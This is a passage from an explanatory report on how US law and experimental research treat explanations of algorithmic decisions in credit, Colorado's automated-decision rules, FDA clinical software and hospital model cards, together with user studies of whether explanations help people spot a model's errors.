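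A lender could offer applicants who want advice several routes to approval and let them choose, since they know their own circumstances best. In B's letter, the lender could state that one more band for either income or address would be enough. This answers much of the objection about cost, but it works best for short lists. With a hundred factors there may be thousands of routes, and the lender still has to select a few. Each additional route also reveals more of the model, which lenders usually want to keep secret. The criticism therefore applies strongly to treating principal reasons as a plan for getting credit, but much less to using them to find mistakes.

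### What a reader can do with the notice

The commentary's advice about four reasons rests on a claim about how much applicants can absorb, but the commentary cites no evidence for that number. It also does not require lenders to test whether people understand their notices. A lender could run a simple test by showing people a notice and asking which record they would check, whether correcting it would be enough for approval, and what they would do next.

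B could answer the first question but not the second from a notice that says only "length of residence". B would probably guess, correctly, that a longer residence is better, but the direction is less obvious for other factors. A person told that "number of accounts" was a reason might close some accounts when having more would help under the model. The commentary allows lenders to omit how a factor affected the applicant, which saves them only a few words and can leave the reader to guess.

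A second set of reasons may add to the confusion. Another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent enquiries. The CFPB explains that listing these factors does not satisfy the ECOA, because they explain the score and not the lender's decision. The distinction is correct, but an applicant may receive both lists in one letter and have to work out that correcting an item on the score list need not change the decision.

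Some consumers who complained about SCHUFA's new score could not apply its full table of points to their own records. An American notice gives consumers far less information, but it helps a reader with little time by picking out a few entries to check first.

### When the lender cannot identify its own reasons

A lender that uses machine learning may know which data its model received but not which of them led to a refusal, a difficulty the drafters of Regulation B had not faced. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told lenders using complex algorithms that the duty to give specific and accurate reasons has no exception for complex technology, so they could not use a model that prevented them from meeting it. In a footnote, the CFPB warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders had to be able to check the accuracy of those approximations,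 which might be impossible with less interpretable models.

The CFPB thus allowed lenders to use models that were not interpretable, but lenders were responsible for establishing why the model refused each applicant. A lender that could not do this with a neural network needed a different model.

A second circular, 2023-03, concerned the sample forms attached to Regulation B, on which lenders can tick common reasons for an adverse decision. The CFPB warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason when the real one was not listed. For instance, if an algorithm refused people because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be inadequate. If a lender reduced someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or goods.

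On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, gives the same three reasons for every document it withdrew. The bureau wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It was also cutting back enforcement and so needed less guidance. Finally, it thought companies and consumers had no strong claim to rely on documents that are generally not binding. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" while its review continued.

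The CFPB withdrew 67 documents that day, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025). NCLC, which supports lawyers who represent consumers, argues that these lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court. A judge need not follow the interpretations but can find their reasoning persuasive.

That reasoning is strongest for the first circular, because the ECOA, Regulation B and the official commentary all remain in force. The commentary requires lenders to state the factors they actually scored, and it makes no exception for lenders whose models are too complex. The bureau does not argue in its notice of withdrawal that such an exception exists. Lenders also have reason to follow the commentary because the ECOA protects those who comply in good faith with the bureau's official interpretations.

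The second circular is easier to dispute. A lender could argue that "purchasing history" is the factor it scored and that the commentary does not require it to explain how that factor affected the decision. The counterargument is that the model scored purchases at particular kinds of shop, so the broader label is not specific. A court could accept either argument, and a lender can no longer rely on the bureau's published opinion to judge which is safer.

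Enforcement has changed more than the law. The Federal Register notice points out that banking regulators, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general share many of the bureau's powers, and applicants can sue under the ECOA themselves. However, applicants have little cause to suspect that a plausible reason is false. Detecting a false reason usually requires access to the model, which a government examiner can get much more easily than a refused applicant.

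### Changes to Regulation B in 2026

The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026 but left the duty to give reasons unchanged. *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, by the law firm Husch Blackwell (2026), lists three major changes, which took effect on 21 July. The bureau removed liability for disparate impact, where a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without intent to discriminate. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it. A separate rule concerned data on small business lending (KPMG, 2026).

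The removal of disparate impact leaves the wording of the notice unchanged but reduces the legal claims an applicant can base on it. Suppose many refused applicants learn that the lender marked them down for length of residence, and that this factor excludes far more members of one ethnic group than of others. Previously, they could have argued under Regulation B that the lender had to justify the factor. Under the CFPB's new reading of the ECOA, the unequal effect alone is not discrimination.

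This change may not last. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development organisations sued the bureau on 29 October, asking a federal court to overturn the three changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, an NCLC press release (Rouzer, 2026).

### Colorado's law on consequential decisions

Regulation B applies only to credit. Americans have no general federal right to the principal reasons when an algorithm ranks them too low for a job or a flat. Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024 to fill this gap, but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. When the governor signed it, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that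 a pending lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay it. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave 1 January as the start date in *A view from DC*.

Colorado's law covers "consequential decisions" about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services. It applies where automated decision-making technology "materially influences" such a decision, meaning that its output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. This threshold is lower than the one in the EU's SCHUFA ruling, where the company had to draw strongly on the score. An employer that gives equal weight to an automated score and an interview would be covered in Colorado.

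If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to provide a "plain language description of the consequential decision and the role" of the technology in it. The deployer must also explain how to request further information, including the types and sources of personal data used, and how to exercise the right to correct errors. The statute does not require the deployer to state why the person was unsuccessful. An employer could write that a system scored all applications and a manager interviewed the ten highest-scoring candidates. This describes the decision and the system's role, but a rejected candidate would not know what lowered their score.

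The 2024 Act would have given the candidate more information, because it required deployers to disclose the "principal reason or reasons" for the decision. The legislature left those words out of the new statute. It also dropped duties that concerned the system as a whole. According to GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, the dropped duties included taking reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, compulsory risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments. Businesses had criticised these duties as too broad, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM.

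Impact assessments would have made companies look for patterns that no individual notice can reveal, though they would not have explained anyone's rejection. A candidate who learns what role a scoring system played in one decision cannot tell whether the system rejects older people more often. State law against discrimination still applies, but someone has to notice the pattern before relying on that law.

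Colorado's new statute requires a developer to give the deployer the information reasonably necessary for the deployer's notices to consumers. The EU AI Act is less clear on this point, since it does not expressly require a provider to equip a bank to explain its decisions. But Colorado's developers may withhold trade secrets if they tell the deployer they are doing so.

The statute also gives people an opportunity for human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be able to override the decision, must not default to the system's output, and must have enough information to understand the system's limitations and the principal factors behind the decision. The statute therefore entitles the reviewer to an explanation that it does not guarantee to the person who asked for the review. The right to correction covers a wrong employment date, for example, but not opinions,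 predictions or scores.

Colorado's attorney general, who had to adopt detailed rules before the law takes effect, proposed restoring the requirement to state the principal reasons. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require deployers to state them "with specificity". As under Regulation B, citing internal standards would not be enough. If a reason involved an inference about the person, such as their socioeconomic status, the deployer would have to identify the inference and the data behind it. If a reason involved a score, the deployer would have to disclose the score.

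In one of the draft's examples, a landlord charges a tenant two months' rent as a deposit instead of one because a system scored the risk of property damage at 82 out of 100. The notice must give the score and state that it came from the tenant's rental history and credit score. The tenant could check both records but would still not know which part of the rental history mattered, how often tenants with a score of 82 damage property, or what score would have kept the deposit at one month's rent.

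The draft would also have had a similar effect to the CFPB's withdrawn 2022 circular. The law firm Fisher Phillips advised employers that they would not be able to use a tool for employment decisions in Colorado if its vendor could not produce the principal reasons for an individual output.

It is debatable whether the attorney general may require companies to give reasons when the legislature removed that requirement. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026) that several provisions of a revised October draft went beyond the statute. An employer could make the same objection to a duty to give reasons. But under the statute, the rules are supposed to ensure that consumers receive "meaningful and understandable information about consequential decisions", and a notice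 without any reason would hardly meet that aim. The department has since adopted final rules. They cover automated decisions about existing loans and specify when a company may decline a request for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2 December 2026).

If applicant B moved to Colorado, the lender's notice would have to include more than federal law requires, whatever the rules contain. The state accepts an ECOA notice in place of its own only if that notice also meets the state's requirements. B's letter would therefore have to give the principal reasons, as federal law requires, and also describe the role of the score and explain how to correct the data behind it, as state law requires. If the lender left out the state's part, B could not sue under the new law, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, the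 attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation, if it can be corrected, before taking action.

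## Clinical software in the United States: reviewing the basis of a recommendation

Makers of medical software in the United States may avoid regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency responsible for medical devices, if the software lets doctors or nurses check the basis for its recommendations about patients. The law relies on these readers being better prepared than people refused a loan or a job, who usually know little about how the scoring system works.

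Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The exemption covers some clinical decision support software, meaning programs that help people prevent, diagnose or treat disease. FDA's current guidance on which programs qualify is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

### The four conditions

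A program must meet four conditions to fall outside the legal definition of a device. First, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the maker must not intend the program to analyse medical images, signals from laboratory diagnostic devices, or patterns from equipment that records signals, such as a heart monitor. Second, the program must work with medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines. Third, it must address its recommendations to a health professional, so an app that advises patients directly does not qualify.

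Under the last condition, the maker must intend the software to enable the professional to "independently review the basis for the recommendations", as quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The review is meant to keep the professional from relying primarily on a recommendation when diagnosing or treating an individual patient.

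The American test is more demanding than Article 13 of the EU AI Act, because a doctor can interpret a risk score without knowing the basis for it. But the test depends on what the software's maker intends, and the statute does not require anyone to find out how many doctors can review the basis for a recommendation.

The statute also does not define "basis". It could mean the evidence and method behind all of a program's recommendations, or the facts and reasoning behind one of them. For older software the difference hardly matters. Suppose a program warns against a drug because the patient's kidneys are weak, and shows both the test result and the guideline it follows. The doctor can check both and see that the warning follows from them. A neural network has no such guideline, so its maker can describe the general evidence in detail without explaining an individual recommendation.

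### How the FDA reads the test

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA asked makers to cover both senses of "basis", though it went into much more detail about the general one. It recommended that the software or its labelling identify the intended users and patients, and the medical information needed as input. It also recommended including a plain-language summary of the logic or method, a description of the data behind it, and the results of validation studies. Doctors could then judge whether the patients in the data resembled their own and whether the software performed badly for some groups. For the individual recommendation, the FDA asked that the software show relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected input.

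The guidance included machine learning among the methods that a maker could summarise, so it did not rule out neural networks. It did not require makers to explain, through feature attribution or otherwise, how the input had led to a particular recommendation. Covington notes that critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, thought the FDA had added conditions that Congress had not enacted.

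The FDA replaced this guidance on 6 January 2026. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that, under the new version, the agency will ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* reports similar leniency for certain prediction software. Such software may still legally be a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements against it.

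In 2022 the FDA preferred that software offer a list of options, because a doctor who sees only one answer may accept it too readily. This concern about automation bias is reasonable, but a list of options does not explain why the software recommends them. A doctor can review one recommendation with clear reasons more easily than five without reasons, so dropping this preference need not make recommendations harder to understand.

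Lawyers disagree about how much the revision matters. Cooley describes the updates as incremental, while Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider them more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA did not ask for public comment first. They also note that the FDA's commissioner presented the revision as promoting innovation in AI, although the guidance does not specifically mention AI. The review condition comes from the statute, so the agency could not abolish it. CITI Program, a training organisation, tells developers in its summary of the new version that transparency "isn't optional" and that the FDA wants clinicians to understand why the software recommends something.

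### One sepsis alert

A hypothetical product illustrates how useful general information is. A neural network estimates hospital patients' risk of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can quickly damage organs and kill. Every hour, it reads 60 entries in each patient's record, including vital signs, laboratory results and the tests that doctors have ordered. It sends an alert when the estimated risk exceeds a set limit.

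The maker describes the training data and reports a validation study of 10,000 hospital stays. Sepsis developed in 500 of them, and the network sent an alert in 400 of those. It also sent an alert in 950 of the other 9,500. The share of alerts that were right is therefore:

400 ÷ (400 + 950) = 0.30

A doctor receives a sepsis alert about a woman who had bowel surgery two days ago. Her heart rate and white blood cell count are high, which could be due to an infection or to the operation itself. The doctor can see from the validation study that about three alerts in ten are right, which justifies examining the patient promptly but not assuming that she has sepsis. The doctor can also check whether the study included people recovering from surgery.

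The same figure applies to every alert, however, so it does not help the doctor work out what prompted this one. The network may have responded to a fall in the patient's blood pressure, to another patient's laboratory result, or to an order for a blood culture, a test that doctors request when they already suspect a bloodstream infection. If the order prompted the alert, the alert partly repeats a colleague's suspicion, and a doctor who treats it as a second opinion counts the same suspicion twice.

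The accuracy figures and the description of the training data would be the same in all three cases. A doctor can use them to judge how much to trust the alerts in general, but nobody can use them to review the basis of this alert.

The statute's fourth condition requires the software to enable the doctor to review the basis for its recommendation. Examining the patient or ordering more tests is not such a review, though the maker could argue that it serves the condition's aim, because a doctor who does so is not relying primarily on the software. If it were enough, almost any alert would meet the condition, since doctors can nearly always examine their patients.

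Showing the patient's data alongside the alert, as the 2022 guidance recommended, might help the doctor notice the misplaced laboratory result among the 60 entries, but the doctor would not know whether it had affected the network's output. A feature attribution that ranked the blood culture order first would reveal the double counting, if the attribution was faithful.

This alert would probably not be exempt anyway. The 2022 guidance listed a sepsis alarm among its examples of regulated devices, and JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* includes time-critical use among the features that can still bring software under FDA oversight. This fits the purpose of the test, because a doctor who has to act within minutes has little time to review the basis of a recommendation.

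A product that loses the exemption can still be sold, but its maker has to follow the rules for medical devices. For higher-risk products, this usually means giving the FDA evidence of safety and performance before sale. The Cures Act thus lets doctors check a recommendation when they can see the grounds for it, and otherwise leaves the checking to the FDA. A neural network that nobody can follow belongs with the FDA, whose experts can still examine the validation study.

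### The 31 source attributes

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, required disclosure about predictive tools whether or not the FDA regulated them. ONC certifies the software that hospitals use for patient records. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

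Since 2012, ONC had required source information for simpler tools, such as a "bibliographic citation" that lets a doctor look up the research or guideline behind a reminder (Federal Register, 2025). Predictive models learn from data and often have no such publication to cite. ONC therefore published a rule in January 2024, known as HTI-1, that required developers of predictive tools to supply a list of "source attributes", often called a model card.

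The rule took effect for these tools in January 2025. ONC had proposed 14 attributes but adopted 31, according to Mondaq's *ONC Steps Into AI Regulation by Imposing Requirements for Predictive Decision Support*. The table summarises the adopted attributes from the regulation's text in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024). The last column counts the items a developer could mark as unavailable.

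| Group | Items | What the developer describes | May be unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who developed and funded the tool, and what it produces | 0 |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients, users and role in decisions | 0 |
| Cautions | 2 | Unsuitable uses, known risks and limitations | 0 |
| Development and inputs | 4 | Selection and relevance of the training data, and use of inputs such as race, sex and date of birth | 0 |
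| Fairness | 2 | Steps to make the output fair and reduce bias | 0 |
| External validation | 4 | Who tested the tool on outside data, where and how | 4 |
| Performance | 5 | Validity and fairness in the developer's own data and in outside data, and studies of the effect on patients | 3 |
| Monitoring | 4 | How anyone checks validity and fairness over time, and the results in local data | 2 |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates and corrects the tool | 2 |

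Every item describes the tool as a whole, much like the instructions for use under the EU AI Act, and none explains an individual alert. For inputs, developers only had to disclose whether the tool used certain personal characteristics, social circumstances and health assessments, so the card for the sepsis alert could omit the blood culture order as an input.

The list was stronger on performance but still had a large gap, because a developer could mark 11 of the 31 items as unavailable, including all the evidence from outside its own data. Suppose another hospital tests the sepsis alert on 10,000 stays, again with 500 cases of sepsis. The network detects only 250 of them and sends 1,900 false alerts. The share of alerts that are right falls to 250 ÷ 2,150, or about 12 percent, while a hospital that saw only the developer's figure would expect 30 percent. The card would at least have shown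 that nobody had supplied outside results, which would give a hospital good reason to run its own test before switching on the alerts.

HTI-1 also required developers to analyse and reduce the risks of each predictive tool they supplied. The analysis had to cover eight characteristics, including "intelligibility", so developers had to consider what might go wrong if people could not understand the tool. The rule set no standard for how understandable the tool had to be.

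### Why the government removed the list

In December 2025, less than a year after the requirement took effect, ONC proposed removing it. The law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC did so because nobody had shown that the cards were clinically useful and because removing them fitted the White House's policy of deregulating AI. ONC adopted the change on 26 October 2026 in its final HTI-5 rule. The duties to supply source attributes and to manage risks end on 28 December 2026.

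Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay critical of the removal, gives ONC's main reasons for it. The office found that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also thought the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, which removes 14 certification criteria and revises seven others.

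The finding about clinicians is plausible, since a doctor treating a patient has little use for a description of how a developer selected training data. But neither Nonalgorithmic nor *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter that welcomes the change, reports how often clinicians opened the cards. The regulation also required access only for "a limited set of identified users", so a hospital did not have to show the cards to every clinician.

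Most commenters on the proposal opposed removing the cards. Nonalgorithmic reports that some argued the real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee software. A committee might study a card once before approving a tool that then runs on 40,000 patients. Counting how often people opened the card would make it look almost useless, even if it had stopped the hospital from buying a bad product. Low use by clinicians is therefore a poor argument against requiring developers to write the card, though it is a good one against putting the card on clinicians' screens.

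ONC's treatment of other requirements makes its position harder to defend. It had also proposed to remove 13 privacy and security criteria, but kept them after most commenters objected. Gayed reports that small and rural providers were especially worried, because they have the least power to demand such features in a contract. The same providers will now have to negotiate for information about predictive tools. Gayed defends treating the two kinds of requirement differently on the grounds that buyers cannot easily verify security themselves, but buyers cannot easily verify a developer's training data either.

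Many tools in hospital record systems fall outside FDA review, as Nonalgorithmic points out, so leaving safety to the FDA does not fill the gap. Makers that rely on the Cures Act exemption must still enable clinicians to review the basis of a recommendation. But the FDA's guidance on how to do this is not binding, and a hospital may not know whether a particular tool is exempt, regulated, or one that the FDA has chosen to leave alone. Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability* calls the cards one of the few federal safeguards for transparency in medical AI.

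From 28 December, a hospital that wants the 31 items has to ask for them in its purchase contract. Large hospitals may well get them. The EHR Association (2026), a group of record-system developers, welcomed the final rule in general terms but did not mention the cards.

### Evidence that a tool works, or an account of how

Many people in medicine think clinicians need proof that a tool works more than an explanation of how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they were right to, because they could see that it helped. On this view, the doctor with the sepsis alert should ask how often the alerts are right in patients like this one, and whether hospitals that use them save more lives. A convincing explanation would not make up for poor results. If only 12 percent of alerts are right, a list of contributing factors might even lead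 doctors to trust the alerts too much.

Performance records can also reveal things that a description of the model would not. Medicare is testing AI for prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides whether to approve a treatment before the patient receives it. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and that the approval rate rose to 84 percent after clinicians reviewed them. Clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI did not, or 58 percent. Reviewers can infer that the lack of an AI approval is weak evidence against a treatment. The AI was not necessarily wrong that often, because a system that refers every doubtful request to a person could produce the same result.

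The comparison with aspirin has limits. Every aspirin tablet contains the same drug that trials tested. A neural network may respond to blood pressure in one patient and to a colleague's test order in the next, and a doctor cannot tell which has happened from an average over both. Drug trials also measure what happens to patients who take the drug, whereas developers often test predictive models only on old records.

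A model can do well on old records for reasons that make it dangerous to use. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a simpler model, whose rules the researchers could read, had learned from the same records that patients with asthma were at lower risk. These patients had in fact survived more often because hospitals gave them more intensive care. Sending them home would have taken away the care that protected them. The researchers decided not to use the neural network because they could not tell what similar patterns it had learned.

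More accuracy testing on similar records would not have exposed this mistake, because the prediction about asthma was correct in those records. A trial in which hospitals followed the model's advice could have exposed it, but only by putting patients at risk. The case is a strong argument that developers and regulators should be able to examine what a model has learned. It is a weaker argument for explaining each output to a doctor, who would see one patient at a time and might never notice the pattern.

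Hospitals deciding whether to buy a tool should first consider evidence of how it performs on data from outside the developer. The doctor with the sepsis alert needs that evidence too, but also needs to know which entries prompted the alert, because two of the three possible causes would be reasons to discount it. That information helps only if it correctly identifies those entries and the doctor uses it to check the record instead of treating it as further proof that the alert is right.

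## Experiments on whether people understand a model they are shown

Researchers have studied whether people use explanations to check a model's output, as the doctor with the sepsis alert would need to. They show groups of people a model's output with different amounts of information about how the model works, and compare how well each group does.

### Four measures of understanding

Experimenters cannot observe understanding directly, so they measure what people can do with a model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people can predict a model's output, whether they follow the model when it is right, and whether they notice when it is badly wrong. The laws on credit and employment add a fourth ability, knowing how to contest a result.

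A person can have one of these abilities without the others. A loan officer who knows the invented points rule can correctly predict applicant A's score of 50, even if A's missed payment really belongs to another customer. But knowing the rule doesn't help the officer notice that mistake. A colleague who has never seen the rule but has read A's bank statements might notice it. An officer who always obeys the score will follow it whenever it is right, without needing to understand it.

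Contesting a decision is harder to measure because it takes several forms. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) lists control over the input data, requests for a revised decision, and audits, which involve much more than reading an explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) requires that a person have enough information to support a demand that the decision be revoked.

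*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes contesting a decision from seeking recourse. A rejected loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts that the lender was right and wants to know what to change. An applicant who contests the refusal believes they would have repaid the loan and needs evidence of this, such as an error in their data whose correction would reverse the decision. An experiment on contesting therefore has to include wrong decisions and test whether people object to them and accept the correct ones.

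Few studies test whether people actually understand the model. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), user studies typically measure how well people do a task, whether they know when to trust the model, or how well they think they understand it.

### The apartment-price experiments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues at Microsoft Research ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and published the final version of their paper in 2021. The participants, lay people recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear regression model.

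The researchers varied how many inputs the model used, two or eight, and whether people could see its workings. The simpler model used this formula:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other model kept these terms and added six more, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. The two models were almost equally accurate, and their rounded predictions were identical on ordinary apartments, so any difference in people's behaviour on those apartments came from how the researchers presented the model.

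The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups of about 250. Four groups saw one version of the model each, and the fifth had no model. Participants practised on ten apartments, learning the real price each time, and then moved on to twelve new ones. For each new apartment, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the selling price. The researchers calculated two differences:

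error in predicting the model = |model's prediction − person's guess of it|

departure from the model = |model's prediction − person's estimate of the price|

A small departure from the model's price was usually a good sign, because on ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the people using it. The last two apartments were exceptions. One, which the researchers had made up, had 726 square feet, one bedroom and three bathrooms. The simpler model priced it at 3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000. With one bathroom, the price would have been $816,000, so the model added $700,000 for two extra bathrooms that a one-bedroom apartment has little use for. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The simpler model priced it at $1,190,000, but it had sold for $649,000.

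People who saw the workings of the two-input model best predicted its output. But on ordinary apartments, they followed their model's predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-input model with its workings hidden. They reported a quarter of a point more confidence in their model on a five-point scale, though this difference did not reappear in the second experiment.

Participants who could see the model's workings stayed closer to its inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment than participants who could not. For the two-bathroom apartment, both groups deviated from the model's estimate by similar amounts, but those who saw the workings estimated the selling price less accurately. Participants who had no model estimated that apartment's price more accurately than those who had one.

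The group that saw all eight weights was the worst at predicting the model's output, strayed furthest from its predictions on ordinary apartments, and made the largest errors in price. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the rest, but the same pattern appeared in the second experiment. Both models are linear and would count as interpretable under the German guide's definition, which considers only structure, even though eight weights were too many for these readers.

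The second experiment divided all prices by ten, in case New York's prices had confused people, and produced much the same results with 750 new participants. In the third, 1,000 people estimated each price before they knew there would be a model, and again after seeing its prediction. The researchers could then measure how far the model had moved them:

weight of advice = |second estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

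Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and settles on $1,000,000 has a weight of advice of 200,000 ÷ 400,000 = 0.5. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the simple visible model and the complex hidden one. Calling the hidden model a "human expert" made no significant difference either. But this time, people who saw the model's workings were no worse at correcting its mistakes.

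### Why visible workings hid the mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two causes. One was information overload, in which the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. The other was anchoring, in which people tend to shift their estimates towards a number they have already seen.

In the first two experiments, people estimated the price while their guess of the model's prediction was still on the screen. Those who knew the formula could work out the model's inflated prediction, so they started from a number that was far too high. Those who did not know it seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout. Their guesses of its prediction were too low, which helped them estimate the price better. In the third experiment, everyone started from their own first estimate, and knowing the formula no longer made price estimates worse.

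The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, removed the guessing step and tested overload directly, using only the two-input model. For the unusual apartments, about half the participants saw a red message warning them about the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to take it into account. As before, among participants who did not get the message, those who saw the model's workings corrected it less than those who did not. With the message, the two groups did not differ significantly, and people departed further from the model's inflated prices.

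Nobody in the fourth experiment guessed the model's prediction, so guessing cannot be the whole cause. It is less certain that overload was a cause, because the formula contained only three numbers, which is little information to take in. The message also both pointed out the layout and asked people to allow for it, so it would have helped just as much if they had already noticed the third bathroom but accepted the price because they could see how the model calculated it. Asking participants afterwards how many bathrooms the apartment had would have helped to separate these explanations.

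The remedy matters more than the cause to a company designing a product. A provider under the EU AI Act might warn deployers about unusual cases instead of explaining each output, and this experiment is good evidence that such warnings work. The researchers also suggested having people make their own estimate before they see the model's, and hiding a model's workings until someone asks to see them.

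Being able to see the formula did help the researchers themselves. They could tell at once that it valued bathrooms too highly, and they designed the unusual apartments to exploit this. As with the pneumonia model, being able to read the rule helped experts looking for its weaknesses, but not people handling one case at a time. The participants were also lay people paid a flat fee regardless of accuracy. Bank staff who price loans every day might do better, although they might also have less time for each case.

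### Explanations of a refused loan

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), tested explanations much closer to those the law requires. Each of the 8,860 adult participants judged five decisions that a simple algorithm had helped to make about fictional applicants. One was a correct approval, one was a correct refusal and three were wrong refusals. Participants imagined being the applicant and either accepted or challenged each decision, earning money for every correct judgement.

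The researchers randomly gave each person one of four explanations. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, with its sources and the average for past applicants, similar to what a person might receive after requesting their personal data. The second listed only the factors the algorithm used, how important each was and the direction of its effect. Austria's data protection authority demanded something similar from the credit agency in the energy customer's case. The third combined elements of both. The fourth added the exact rule behind the decision, the kind of information SCHUFA now publishes. The table's last three columns give the difference from the data list in percentage points.

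| Share of participants who | Data list | Factors used | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged a refusal based on a wrong entry | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged a refusal that relied on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged a refusal that ignored relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Identified the most important factor | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
| Thought the information was sufficient | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
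| Felt confident about challenging wrong decisions | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

People who learned how the algorithm worked were better at naming its most important factor and felt more confident, but they accepted more of the wrong refusals. A company that tested its letters only by asking customers whether they felt well informed would have chosen one of the worse explanations.

The exception was the wrong entry, a debt collection that appeared in the algorithm's data but not in the applicant's profile. More than nine in ten people challenged that refusal, whichever explanation they had. The factor list may have helped slightly because it left fewer entries to compare. The other two errors were in the algorithm's logic. In one, it refused a person with an income of £280,000 without considering the income. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the logic checked whether the algorithm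 had followed it and stopped asking whether it made sense.

The best evidence for this comes from the last two groups, whose explanations were identical except that one included the rule. Adding the rule reduced the share who challenged the one-factor refusal from 71 to 59 percent, and the share who challenged the refusal that ignored relevant facts from 36 to 31 percent. The other comparisons are harder to interpret because only the data list showed the neglected income beside the average for past applicants, a strong hint that something was wrong. Its readers may have done better because of that hint rather than because they weren't shown the algorithm's logic. Every group received an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether any of the four was better than none.

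The overall scores are also less informative than the results for each kind of error. People with the data list judged 82 percent of decisions correctly, compared with 75 percent for those who also had the rule. But a participant who accepted the approval and challenged every refusal without reading anything would have scored 80 percent, more than the average in any of the other three groups. Participants did not do this, since about 94 percent accepted the correct refusal.

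Participants who accepted a wrong refusal may not all have misunderstood it. The researchers counted a refusal as wrong if they predicted that the applicant would not miss payments. A participant who read that the lender refuses anyone with a recent debt collection might have taken this as a harsh but clear policy. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that affected people need to know a system's purpose and the values behind its use as well as its mechanics. Applicants who knew that the rule was meant to predict missed payments could object that a very high income also affects that risk. The paper does not test its claim, but the FCA's participants seem to have lacked this kind of information.

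### When explanations helped

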